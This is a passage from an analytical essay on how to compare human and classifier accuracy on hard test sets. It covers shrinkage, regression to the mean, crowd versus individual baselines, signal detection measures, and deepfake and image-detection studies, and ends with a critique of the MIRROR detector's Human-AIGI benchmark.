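If there is no money for new ratings and the panel is too small to divide, the researcher can pull each average towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. With a Beta(7,3) prior, the estimate for an item is

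(7 + number of right answers) / (10 + number of raters)

This is like adding ten imaginary raters to each item, seven of whom were right. An item with one right answer out of five then has an estimated true rate of 8/15, or 53%, instead of 20%. Items with no right answers get 47%, and those with two get 60%. The estimates average 58% over the 203 flagged items, the same as the expected score of fresh raters.

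The prior has to suit the items. Its mean should match the overall average, and the number of imaginary raters should be n(1 − R)/R, where n is the number of real raters per item and R is the reliability. With five raters and a reliability of 1/3, this gives ten imaginary raters. The ten images differ more, so they need only about 3.5 imaginary raters. Image J, which one of five raters judged correctly, would then have an estimated rate of 37% rather than 53%. If people are much better on authentic images than on generated ones, each category should have its own prior, because otherwise the formula pulls the estimates for both towards an average that is wrong for each.

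Shrinkage is useful for estimating how people would do on a hard set, but not for counting hard items. In the example, 90 items have true rates below 50%, but only about ten items, those with no right answers, get estimates that low. Five answers per item are too few to identify the others.

### QuALITY, a test that used new raters

QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, is a good example of a hard set that avoids this error. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to measure how well language models understand long texts. Its passages are about 5,000 words or word fragments long, and each question has four possible answers. Researchers have since used it in experiments on whether people can judge debates between AI systems.

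The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, so they had five people try each question with a time limit. Each person read the question, had 40 seconds with the passage, and then had 5 seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of the five people got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions met that standard.

A separate group read the passages without a time limit and answered the same questions. Their majority vote and the question writer's answer together determined the reference label. The researchers dropped questions without a majority answer and those that most of these readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. This made questions less likely to be "hard" only because they were badly written.

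Pang and colleagues then recruited three new people for each of 367 questions to measure human accuracy. None of them had worked on those passages before, and their answers did not affect the reference labels. They presumably had no time limit either. Their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

By definition, the five timed raters scored at most 40% on every hard question. If the researchers had reported that as human performance, their best model, which scored 46.7% on the hard questions, would have seemed better than people. Compared with the new raters, it was 42 points behind. (This was in 2021, and the comparison says nothing about current models.)

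The rise from at most 40% to 89.1% isn't all regression to the mean, because the new raters had more time and their score is a majority vote. If their errors were independent and all hard questions were equally difficult, three people who were each right about 80% of the time would reach 89% by majority vote. The percentages correspond to 147 right answers on 165 hard questions and 196 on 202 others, so the 8-point gap between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points.

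Pang and colleagues did not give the hard questions to a new group with the same 45-second limit, which would have shown how much of the timed raters' low score was bad luck. They didn't need to, because they wanted to compare models with people who had read the text properly.

### Items chosen by a model's mistakes

Choosing items by a model's errors creates the opposite bias. In the first example, the classifier is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 items. If the researcher calls those items hard, the classifier scores 0% on them, while people still score 70%. People then seem to lead by 70 points, although they are 10 points behind on the whole set. BIG-Bench Hard has a milder form of this bias because it includes only tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average person.

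Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, sorted images both ways. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. On 10,000 of them, three sets of human answers were 82% to 83% correct, and 13 classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% correct.

An image's difficulty for machines was measured by how many of 12 classifiers got it right. The remaining classifier was then tested, so no classifier helped choose the images for its own test. As the share of the 12 that were right increased, the tested classifier's accuracy rose almost exactly in line with it (a slope of 1.00), while human accuracy hardly changed (a slope of 0.08). People did only about 8 percentage points worse on images that all 12 missed than on images that all 12 got right.

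The classifiers' tendency to make similar mistakes explains this difference better than careless human answers do. The classifiers still agreed more with each other than with people when Liu and colleagues trained them on different people's labels or used different network designs. Carelessness can't explain most of the difference, because even if one in five human answers had been careless, the slope would have fallen by only about a fifth.

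When Liu and colleagues instead sorted the images by how long people took or how much they disagreed, both people and classifiers did worse on the images that were hard for people. The classifiers' drop is the more reliable finding, because their answers did not determine which images counted as hard. If the same human answers supplied both the disagreement score and the accuracy, the drop for people would be partly circular.

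Images that people found hard were therefore often hard for these machines too, but people did nearly as well on the images that were hard for the machines as on any others. With text, Pang and colleagues similarly found that nearly all their models did worse on the questions that the timed raters had found hard. This pattern may not hold for newer models or for generated media, where people and detectors may rely on quite different clues.

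The bias is also harder to correct in a model's score than in people's scores. Most classifiers give the same answer every time they see an image, so running one again won't produce a fresh score. A different classifier may share the first one's mistakes. The alternative is to collect new items of the same kind, which can be harder than expected.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) drew new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, from the same sources as the originals and followed the original procedures closely. Models still lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones.

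Models that scored higher on the original test images tended to lose less accuracy on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This suggests that circular analysis was not the main cause of the drop, even though developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original images. If it were, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning.

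Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images. A lower score on new items therefore doesn't by itself show that the old score was inflated. The researcher should also have one group of people judge a random mixture of old and new items, to check whether the two sets are equally difficult.

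## Comparing a classifier with people

"Human performance" can mean the accuracy of the average individual, of a crowd score (one judgement per item, pooled from several raters), or of the best experts. These figures can differ widely. A detector that is 95% accurate would do better than the typical member of the panel that Russell and colleagues hired to spot AI-generated articles, but worse than the panel's majority vote.

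### Individuals, crowds and experts

If each of n independent raters has a probability p of judging an item correctly, and n is odd, the chance that most of them are right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| Share of people who would be right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
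| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 24% | 11% |

Pooling makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct, so it does harm on misleading items.

Raters' average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how accurate a crowd's vote will be. The earlier example of a cut-off had 1,000 items, 800 with a true rate of 75% and 200 with a true rate of 35%. A single rater would average 67%, a vote of five 76%, and a vote of fifteen 81%. Larger panels would do no better, because they would get nearly all of the 800 right and nearly all of the 200 wrong. If all 1,000 items had a true rate of 67%, a large enough panel would get almost all of them right.

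Crowd scores are especially easy to misuse on hard sets. If a case counts as hard when most raters got it wrong, the majority vote of those same raters scores 0% on the hard set by definition. The crowd score therefore has to come from different raters.

In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested individuals and crowds on two sets of 1,000 videos, half real and half deepfakes. DF40 uses YouTube footage with clear, mostly frontal faces. For CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves doing everyday things at home, such as drinking from a mug. For each set, 100 people judged 60 videos each, so each video received about six answers.

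On DF40, individuals averaged 74.3% and the crowd scored 89.0%. On CharadesDF, the figures were 78.4% and 92.8%. For six raters, with ties settled at random, the formula predicts crowd scores of 88.9% and 92.9%. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out two opposing effects. The researchers gave more weight to confident answers and to people who did well on other videos, which should raise the crowd score, and the videos differed in difficulty, which should lower it.

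The best individual's accuracy is harder to measure, because with only 60 videos each, some people will do well by chance. Scores on DF40 ranged from 30% to 98%. If all 100 people had a true accuracy of 74%, the top score would still be about 87%. The actual scores varied about twice as much as luck would explain, so some people are better at this, but the top scorer's true accuracy is probably below 98%. A researcher who wants an expert baseline should choose the experts on one set of items and score them on another.

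Researchers face the same choice with classifiers. Postiglione and colleagues trained 32 detector designs on three collections of videos, which gave 95 usable detectors. These averaged 61.0% on DF40, 13 points below the average person. But when the researchers pooled the detectors as well as the people, the detectors reached 86.9%, only two points below the crowd. Only a third of the detectors had trained on DF40's training videos. Nobody would deploy an average detector, so a comparison with the best one, chosen on separate data, would be more useful.

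On CharadesDF, it is much clearer that people outperform the detectors. The detectors averaged 53.7%, and pooling raised this only to 60.7%. This may be partly because the face-detection software found no faces in 221 of the 1,000 videos. People can still judge such videos from other clues, but a detector that analyses faces has little to analyse.

### A 2023 study of fake speech

One experiment shows how much the comparison depends on the human baseline and the detector's training data. For *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 speakers of English or Mandarin. The researchers took real recordings of one woman in each language and synthesised the same sentences in her voice. About half the participants heard 20 single clips and said whether each was real or fake. The others heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a fake version of one sentence, and tried to pick the fake.

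Participants were right about 70% of the single clips and 86% of the pairs. The 73% in the paper's abstract covers only the fake single clips. Participants recognised 68% of the real ones.

To compare people with detectors, Mai and colleagues used a measure that does not depend on where a judge draws the line between real and fake. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers combined the two into a single score. Any threshold on such a score gives a true positive rate (the share of fakes it catches) and a false positive rate (the share of real clips it wrongly flags). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every threshold.

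The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real clip, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Judge | AUC on single clips |
|---|---|
| Individual listeners | 74% |
| Crowd (average score for each clip) | 96% |
| Detector trained on the same speakers and synthesiser | 100% |
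| Detector trained on other speech collections | 25% |

This table could support the claim that detectors beat people (100% against 74%), that the two are about equal (100% against 96%), or that people do much better (74% against 25%), even though all three comparisons use the same kind of neural network. The large difference between the last two rows comes from familiarity with the material, an advantage people lacked because they were unlikely to know the speakers.

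An AUC of 25% is worse than guessing. It means that in three quarters of the pairs of one real and one fake clip, the detector gave the real clip the more suspicious score. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 75%, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples of the new material.

The AUC is also the accuracy a judge would have on random pairs of one real and one fake item. People's 86% on pairs is well above 74%, probably because both clips in a pair had the same wording, so listeners could compare them directly. Comparing that 86% with a detector's accuracy on single clips would be unfair. The detector should get the same pairs and count as right when it gives the fake the higher score.

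Before the test, half the participants listened to five examples of fake speech. This raised their confidence-weighted accuracy by about four points, but the crowd's AUC was slightly lower with the examples (94%) than without (96%). Replaying clips or spending longer on the task made little difference. The synthesiser was already dated in 2023, so these results are useful for learning about method rather than for judging how well people can recognise current synthetic voices.

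### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes a judge with two numbers. Let H be the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and F the share of real items that the judge calls fake. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of how fake it seems. Impressions of real and fake items form two overlapping bell curves, and the judge answers "fake" when an impression exceeds a threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The judge leans towards "real" when c is positive and towards "fake" when it is negative.

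In the ten-image example, raters called 52% of the generated images and 28% of the authentic ones "generated", so their d′ is 0.63 and their c is 0.27. The detector's rates were 80% and 20%, which give a d′ of 1.68 and no bias (c = 0). The people who judged single speech clips had a d′ of about 1.07 and leaned very slightly towards "fake" (c = −0.08).

It's better to calculate d′ for each person and then average the results than to pool everyone's answers first, because pooling can make people look less able than they are. Suppose two people both have a d′ of about 2, but one leans strongly towards "real" (H = 50%, F = 2%) and the other towards "fake" (H = 98%, F = 50%). Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3.

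Accuracy on fakes alone can be misleading. If people answer "real" 60% of the time whatever they see, they will score 40% on a hard set made up only of fakes, while a program that always answers "fake" will score 100%. The program seems to lead by 60 points, although neither can distinguish real from fake and both would score 50% on a balanced set.

Real detectors can behave almost like this. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested students and detectors on face images and on videos, with equal numbers of real and fake items. The table shows the better of two detectors for each type of item, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

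| Judge | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, face images | 31% | 33% | 49% | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Detector, face images | 97% | 3% | 97% | 3.76 | 0.00 |
| People, videos | 50% | 25% | 63% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Detector, videos | 83% | 86% | 49% | −0.13 | −1.02 |

If the researchers had shown only the fake videos, the detector would have been more accurate than people, at 83% to 50%. With the real videos included, people were more accurate, at 63% to 49%, because the detector called nearly everything fake.

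A hard set that is mostly fakes, like the one in the ten-image example, causes a milder form of this problem. Choosing equal numbers of the hardest items from each category avoids it.

### People against detectors on video

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that machines excel at detecting fake images, while people have an advantage with videos. Each of 2,203 students judged 200 faces, and each of 1,901 judged 70 ten-second videos. The average student had an AUC of 0.53 on faces and 0.67 on videos.

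However, the images and videos differed in more than movement. The image detectors were designed to find traces left by generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and the fake faces came from a generator of that type. The researchers deliberately chose video detectors that had not trained on the collection the test videos came from. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector works on new material, but it means the results can't separate the effect of video from the effect of unfamiliar material.

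Another study gives good reason to suspect unfamiliarity. In *FakeParts*, Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on new fake videos, some fully generated and others real footage with small edits, such as a removed object. One detector, CNNDetection, flagged only about 0.1% of the fakes, although it appears to be the program that scored 97% on faces in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. It analyses videos one frame at a time, so movement can't explain the failure.

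In the *FakeParts* study, people were 75% accurate and the best detector, C2P-CLIP, was 65% accurate. But they had very different thresholds for calling a video fake. People flagged about 73% of the fakes and 24% of the real videos, while C2P-CLIP flagged about 30% of the fakes and only 0.4% of the real videos. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 for people and 2.1 for the detector. If the detector's scores followed two bell curves, a neutral threshold would raise its accuracy to about 86%, above people's 75%.

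That estimate is rough, because C2P-CLIP caught every face swap but only 13% to 40% of the other kinds of fake, a pattern two bell curves would not produce. Still, the detector almost never flags a real video, so it could use a lower threshold, and its 65% accuracy depends as much on where the threshold is set as on its ability.

Brison and colleagues also report average precision, which measures how well a judge ranks fakes above real videos. C2P-CLIP scores 0.987 and people score 0.755. There seems to be an error in the calculation, though, so this lead may not be good evidence for the detector. The paper reports an average precision of 0.058 for CNNDetection. The accuracy figures imply equal numbers of real and fake videos, in which case even a detector that ranked every real video above every fake would score about 0.31.

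*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean d′ of 7.01 for people, the most extreme figure in recent work, and a mean of 1.18 for the best detector on this measure. A d′ of 7 would mean an AUC above 99.9999%, but the paper reports an AUC of 93.1% for people, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1.

The difference comes from how the calculation treats zeros. In six of the seven comparisons, people wrongly flagged none of the 40 real clips. The formula requires z(0), which is minus infinity, so a researcher has to substitute a small number for zero. The published values fit a substitute of one in ten billion, for which z is −6.36. The paper also reports a bias of magnitude 6.36 for MesoNet, a detector that called every clip fake.

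Forty clips are too few to show that people make fewer than one false alarm in ten billion. A common correction is to count half a false alarm, or 0.5 in 40, which lowers the mean d′ to about 2.9. If people had wrongly flagged one real clip, the mean d′ would have been about 2.6.

The human score in this study is also a crowd score. Hasan and colleagues had 271 people rate 20 silent five-second clips each, from a pool of 320, and averaged about 17 answers per clip. They compared this average with each of ten detectors separately. The crowd did better, with an AUC of 93% against 72% for the best detector, but this doesn't show that a typical person would beat the best detector.

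MesoNet is a real example of a program that always answers "fake". It caught 100% of the fakes, while the crowd caught 71%. It would have ranked above people and every other detector on a test containing only fakes.

The crowd was very cautious about calling clips fake. It caught only 47.5% of the fakes from the newest generators, although its AUC on them was 91%. Most of these fakes had higher average scores than the real clips, but many were still below the threshold for "fake". A lower threshold would have caught more of them but caused a few false alarms.

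Some comparisons favour the classifier. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues found that all five of their detectors beat 110 people on the same 40 videos, half of them fake, even though the participants had the help of knowing the proportion of fakes and learning the right answer after each video. All the videos came from one published collection, FakeAVCeleb, so a detector trained on other videos from it would have had the kind of advantage that produced an AUC of 100% in the speech study.

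People have generally done better than existing detectors on unfamiliar video, while detectors can do much better on material like their training data. This reading of the results is more plausible than the idea that people are better at judging video in general. But most of these detectors are several years old, and newer ones may do better on unfamiliar material.

### Whether the same items are hard for both

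Two judges with the same accuracy can make completely different mistakes. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, tested this with 60 real videos and 60 deepfakes from a collection published by Facebook. They sorted the deepfakes by eye into five groups of 12, from "very easy" to "very difficult" to spot. Sixty people at their research institute then judged 40 videos each. After the researchers excluded five inattentive people, each video had about 19 answers.

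Since the researchers graded the videos by difficulty before anyone rated them, regression to the mean can't explain people's low scores on the difficult ones. People recognised 71.1% of the "easy" fakes but only 24.5% of the "very difficult" ones. They were right about 82.2% of the real videos, so their low score on the difficult fakes partly reflects a tendency to answer "real".

The researchers also trained two detector designs on each of two other collections, for four detectors in total. On test videos from their own training collections, all four had an AUC of almost 100%. On the Facebook videos, all four did worse than people, whose combined scores had an AUC of 87.5%. The detectors did worst on the fakes that people found easiest, and some detectors caught fakes that fooled most people.

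The pattern appeared in all four detectors, which makes it more convincing. But each group had only 12 fakes, so a detector that caught half of a group could have a true detection rate between about 25% and 75%. Korshunov and Marcel say that people's and machines' perceptions "do not correlate", but they compared group averages and did not report a correlation across individual videos. The results also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set so that 10% of fakes would pass as real in each detector's own development data. Those thresholds might let through a different share of the fakes in Facebook's videos.

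This contrasts with the study of small photographs by Liu and colleagues, in which classifiers also did worse on images that people found hard. A blurred photograph of a cat gives both people and classifiers less information. A crude face swap may be obvious to a person because the face looks wrong, but be missed by a detector that relies on traces of a particular generator. The evidence on fakes is mixed, though. Hashmi and colleagues describe a study of fake speech in which people and detectors had the same strengths and weaknesses.

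Postiglione and colleagues found that some causes of difficulty in their videos were shared by people and detectors, while others were not. On DF40, people's accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, and the detectors' rose from 61% to 69%. Image noise and colour balance mattered more consistently for detectors than for people. Together, the measured features explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy between videos.

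The researchers also looked at confident mistakes, in which the pooled score was more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. People's confident mistakes were mostly fakes they accepted as real (14 of 19 on DF40 and all eight on CharadesDF). The detectors' confident mistakes were all real videos they flagged as fake (one on DF40 and seven on CharadesDF). People and detectors never made a confident mistake on the same video, and averaging their pooled scores removed all of these mistakes.

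The opposite directions are informative, but people and detectors made too few mistakes for the lack of overlap to show whether they fail on different videos more often than chance would predict. With 19 mistakes on one side and one on the other among about 1,000 videos, chance would produce an average overlap of 0.02 videos. On CharadesDF, it would be less than 0.1.

Averaging human ratings with detector outputs raised accuracy on DF40 from 89.0% for people alone to 94.1%. On CharadesDF, it made almost no difference (92.8% and 92.4%) because the detectors added little useful information. Combining the two works best when people and detectors are both reasonably accurate and make different mistakes.

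### The analysis to run

People and the classifier should judge the same items with the same information. Korshunov and Marcel showed people an enlarged view of the face beside each video because their detectors analysed only the face. Hasan and colleagues removed the sound for both people and the classifier. If people can hear a voice that the classifier doesn't process, they may outperform it because of the soundtrack.

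The researcher should choose the human baseline before looking at the results. The average individual is an appropriate baseline for a tool that would replace one moderator. A crowd score suits a service that already collects several judgements per item, and an expert baseline suits forensic work. Reporting more than one baseline is helpful, as long as the classifier's score is labelled to match, as coming from a typical detector, the best detector chosen on separate data, or a pool of detectors.

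The hard set should contain both categories, and the report should give the error rate for each. Overall accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends on both sensitivity and the choice of threshold. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it requires people to give graded ratings rather than only "real" or "fake".

Readers also need a comparison at matched operating points, meaning thresholds at which people and the classifier have the same false alarm rate. If people flag 24% of real videos as fake, the researcher can set the classifier's threshold so that it also flags 24%, then compare the share of fakes each catches. The researcher should choose the threshold using separate items and report any difference in false alarm rates on the test items, because users would face the same mismatch with new material.

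Finally, the margin of error has to account for the choice of items as well as the choice of raters. A simple method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Draw a random sample of the real items and another of the fake items, each as large as the original group, and allow repeats.
2. Draw a random sample of raters in the same way, and keep only their answers to the chosen items.
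3. Calculate the human score, the classifier's score and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Scoring the classifier and people on the same items matters because the effect of an easy item that raises both scores largely cancels out in the difference. Resampling both items and raters tends to overstate the uncertainty slightly, but this is a safer error than resampling only one.

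Resampling can't remove the bias introduced by using human ratings to choose a hard set, so the human score in step 3 still has to come from new raters.

In the video test by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of videos, because there were 1,901 students but only 70 videos. The detector's 49% has a margin of about 8 points either way. If the students' averages for individual videos had a standard deviation of 20 points within each category, the students' 14-point lead would have a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24 points. Halving the width of that interval would take about 280 videos, and recruiting more students would hardly change it.

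## A published claim checked: the Human-AIGI benchmark

In *MIRROR*, a February 2026 paper about an image detector of the same name, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions claim that the detector surpasses people on the generated images that people find hardest. They call this the "superhuman crossover" and built a benchmark, Human-AIGI, to show when a detector reaches it. (AIGI stands for AI-generated image.)

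The researchers had a good reason to build the Human-AIGI benchmark. Existing benchmarks cover many generators and subjects, but they don't measure where people start to fail, so they can't show whether a detector improves on human judgement for the most deceptive images. The researchers also wanted to know when a detector could replace expert reviewers.

### The detector and the study

MIRROR checks how well it can rebuild an image from patterns found in real photographs. An existing vision model, DINOv3, converts each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. MIRROR then rebuilds each patch from a few of 4,096 stored patterns, which it learned from 200,000 photographs, and measures the error. The error should be small for a real photograph and larger for a generated image with, for example, inconsistent lighting. A classifier trained on real photographs and the output of one generator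 uses the errors to decide whether the image is real or generated. On Human-AIGI, this method scored 89.8% in one test, compared with 83.7% for a classifier that used DINOv3's numbers directly.

The benchmark has over 30,000 images from 27 generators. The researchers recruited 50 people, a mix of lay users, computer-vision experts and experts in detecting generated images. Participants judged, without outside help, whether each image they saw was real or AI-generated. The researchers also recorded how realistic each image seemed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and how long the person took to answer.

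The images came from a benchmark in *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests whether generators can follow complicated instructions. Some of its 1,080 prompts list about 25 objects to include in one picture, and others describe scenes that follow an invented rule. The prompts were not written to produce convincing fake photographs, so the results may not apply to the images a forger would choose to post.

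### The rule for hard images

A generated image x belongs to the "human-imperceptible" subset if

S(x) ≥ τ or RT(x) > μ + σ

where S(x) is its realism score, τ is the realism cut-off, RT(x) is the response time, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of response times across the benchmark.

The rule doesn't depend on whether people got the image right. If the mean response time is 6 seconds and the standard deviation is 4, an image that every participant correctly identifies as generated, but only after 11 seconds, would count as human-imperceptible. A picture with 25 objects takes a while to inspect, so the time condition may select cluttered images as well as convincing ones.

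The researchers leave out several details that a reader needs to judge the hard set:

- **The realism cut-off.** The text and tables give no value for τ.
- **The number of raters per image.** If 50 people gave one answer for each of 30,000 images, each person would judge 600. Five answers per image would mean 3,000 each, or nearly seven hours at eight seconds per image. Most images therefore probably had very few raters, or people judged only a sample.
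- **Whose scores defined the hard set.** The researchers mention lay users' pooled results when they describe the chart of hard images, which suggests that lay users' scores defined it, but they don't say so directly.
- **Fresh raters.** The researchers don't mention any.

The paper gives human accuracy only for the full set. The figures for people on the hard set come from the *MIRROR* code repository and are approximate.

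| Judge | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 76.9% | about 55% |
| Computer-vision experts | 88.3% | about 73% |
| Detection experts | not given in text or tables | not given |
| MIRROR | 89.6% | 89.5% |

### Missing photographs

The researchers describe MIRROR's scores as balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fakes. However, the Human-AIGI scores almost certainly come from fakes alone. The detector FatFormer scores 0.1% on images from the generator GPT-Image. A detector that calls nearly everything real would get that score on fakes, but its balanced accuracy would be about 50%. According to the appendix, the researchers added photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection, when they scored two other benchmarks that contain only fakes, but they describe no such step for Human-AIGI.

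Those two benchmarks show how misleading a fakes-only score can be. For each detector, the paper gives the accuracy on fakes and the average of the accuracies on fakes and real photographs. The accuracy on photographs is therefore twice the average minus the accuracy on fakes. By this calculation, the detector UnivFD accepts only about 52% of real photographs as real, while B-Free accepts 99.6%. Yet UnivFD scores higher than B-Free on Human-AIGI's hard set, at 83.6% versus 80.8%.

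The same calculation doesn't work for MIRROR. For each of the ten other detectors, the accuracies on photographs calculated from the two benchmarks agree to within about 0.1 points, as they should if both benchmarks use the same photographs. For MIRROR, the two figures are 98.1% and 99.0%, and its averages are identical to its scores on fakes alone. Most likely, MIRROR's averages leave out the photographs.

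MIRROR doesn't call every image fake. Its balanced accuracy on WildRF, a set of real and generated images from social media, is about 96.7%, so it wrongly flags at most about 7% of the real ones. But readers can't tell from the paper how often it would wrongly flag real photographs comparable to the Human-AIGI images, or how often the participants wrongly flagged real photographs.

### Does MIRROR beat earlier detectors?

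On the hard set, MIRROR scored 89.5%, 2.6 points higher than DDA, the best earlier detector in the comparison. The whole lead comes from two of the 27 generators. MIRROR detected 62.5% of the hard images from FLUX.1-Krea-dev, compared with DDA's 18.5%, and 81.5% of those from GPT-Image, compared with 45.8%. On the other 25 generators, DDA scored slightly higher, with 91.3% to MIRROR's 90.9%.

The lead could still be useful in practice. The people who run a detector can't choose which generator a forger will use, and MIRROR's worst score for any generator is 52.5%, compared with 18.5% for DDA.

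The averages also give each generator equal weight, even though some contributed far more hard images than others. Every detector's score for the generator show-o2-1.5B is a multiple of one seventh, so that generator probably contributed only seven hard images. The same reasoning gives about 274 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 3,100 for the whole hard set. If every image counts equally, MIRROR detects about 84% of the hard images and DDA about 79%. This increases MIRROR's lead, but MIRROR does worse on the hard set than its nearly identical averages of 89.6% and 89.5% suggest.

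A later paper, *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ranked the two detectors in a different order. It set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of real images. On fakes made from ordinary photographs, DDA then caught 72.7%, B-Free 65.3% and MIRROR 56.2%. Matching the false alarm rates makes this a fairer comparison, but the fakes were altered versions of real photographs, some barely changed. DDA had trained on real photographs that a program had taken apart and rebuilt, so these fakes probably suited it. On the most heavily altered images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, MIRROR caught 90.3% and DDA 63.3%.

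MIRROR therefore probably caught more of the Human-AIGI fakes than earlier detectors did, but this isn't good evidence that it is better in general. Other researchers may not have been able to check the result, because the repository still listed the benchmark as "coming soon" in May 2026. Detectors have also improved since then. In November, *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported a mean AUC of 98.2% for a new detector on 24 test sets, compared with 94.0% for the best existing detector it tested.

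### Does it beat people?

The evidence that MIRROR outperforms people is strongest for lay users. On the full set, where selection isn't a problem, it caught about 13 percentage points more of the fakes than they did. Its lead of about 35 points on the hard set is probably overstated. If the images were selected using lay users' own ratings, regression to the mean would lift a new group of lay users above the original group's 55%, though probably not above the 76.9% that lay users averaged on the full set. With a reliability of 0.5, for example, the new group's expected score would be roughly 66%, still well below MIRROR's.

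The lead over computer-vision experts on the full set is only 1.3 points. The researchers don't report how many of the 50 participants were computer-vision experts. If there were 15 and their scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, their average would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

MIRROR has a larger lead over these experts on the hard set, 89.5% to about 73%. If the images were selected using only lay users' ratings, regression to the mean is not a serious problem here, because the experts are effectively fresh raters. But if the experts' 73% gives every image equal weight, the comparable figure for MIRROR is about 84%, and its lead is 11 points instead of 16.

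Adding real photographs could change these comparisons in either direction. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, analysts with some experience in digital forensics wrongly flagged about 30% of real images before training. If the computer-vision experts made this mistake as often and MIRROR rarely did, MIRROR's advantage would be larger than these comparisons suggest. But the experts could be the better judges overall if they rarely flagged real photographs and MIRROR often did.

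### Could it replace expert review?

The study doesn't support this conclusion. The computer-vision experts were used to looking at images but were not forensic experts, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the participants, the detection experts most resemble professional reviewers, and the paper describes them as the human limit that MIRROR is still approaching as its underlying vision model gets larger. So by the researchers' own account, MIRROR has not overtaken the people it would need to replace. The evidence better fits their more modest claim, made elsewhere in the paper, that MIRROR can serve as an assistive tool.

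False alarms matter even more in this role. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submitted images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real images. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 real images. Somebody would still have to review all 585, and about 85% of them would be real.

Reviewers also deal with material that Human-AIGI was not designed to cover. Fu and colleagues tested MIRROR on images of receipts, invoices and other documents, half of them real and half AI-generated or AI-edited. Its accuracy was 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Human reviewers can also check where a file came from or contact the sender, which the participants in this study could not do.

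### The smallest study that would settle it

The researchers could answer some of these questions without recruiting anyone, by publishing the realism cut-off, each participant's answers, and MIRROR's scores on a set of real photographs. If participants also judged real images, their answers on those images would show how often each group raised false alarms.

Comparing MIRROR with expert reviewers would take one new experiment:

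1. Draw 200 fakes at random from the hard set, and add 200 real photographs with similar subjects, sizes and file formats. MIRROR should not have trained on any of them.
2. Recruit 20 detection experts who took no part in the original study. Tell them that half the images are real, and have each expert judge all 400 in random order, with a confidence rating and no feedback.
3. Choose MIRROR's threshold on separate photographs so that its false alarm rate matches the experts' as closely as possible.
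4. Compare the share of fakes that MIRROR catches with the average expert's share, and resample both images and experts to estimate the uncertainty.

This would take 8,000 judgements, about an hour's work for each expert at ten seconds per image. A study of this size is realistic, since *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* describes a human study with 192 participants and 240 test images. If the experts' individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and the average scores for individual fakes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between MIRROR and the experts would be about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to confirm a lead as large as the one MIRROR appears to have over the computer-vision experts on the hard set. Confirming a gap of only two or three points would take several times as many images, as well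 as more experts.

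## What item difficulty shows about spotting generated media

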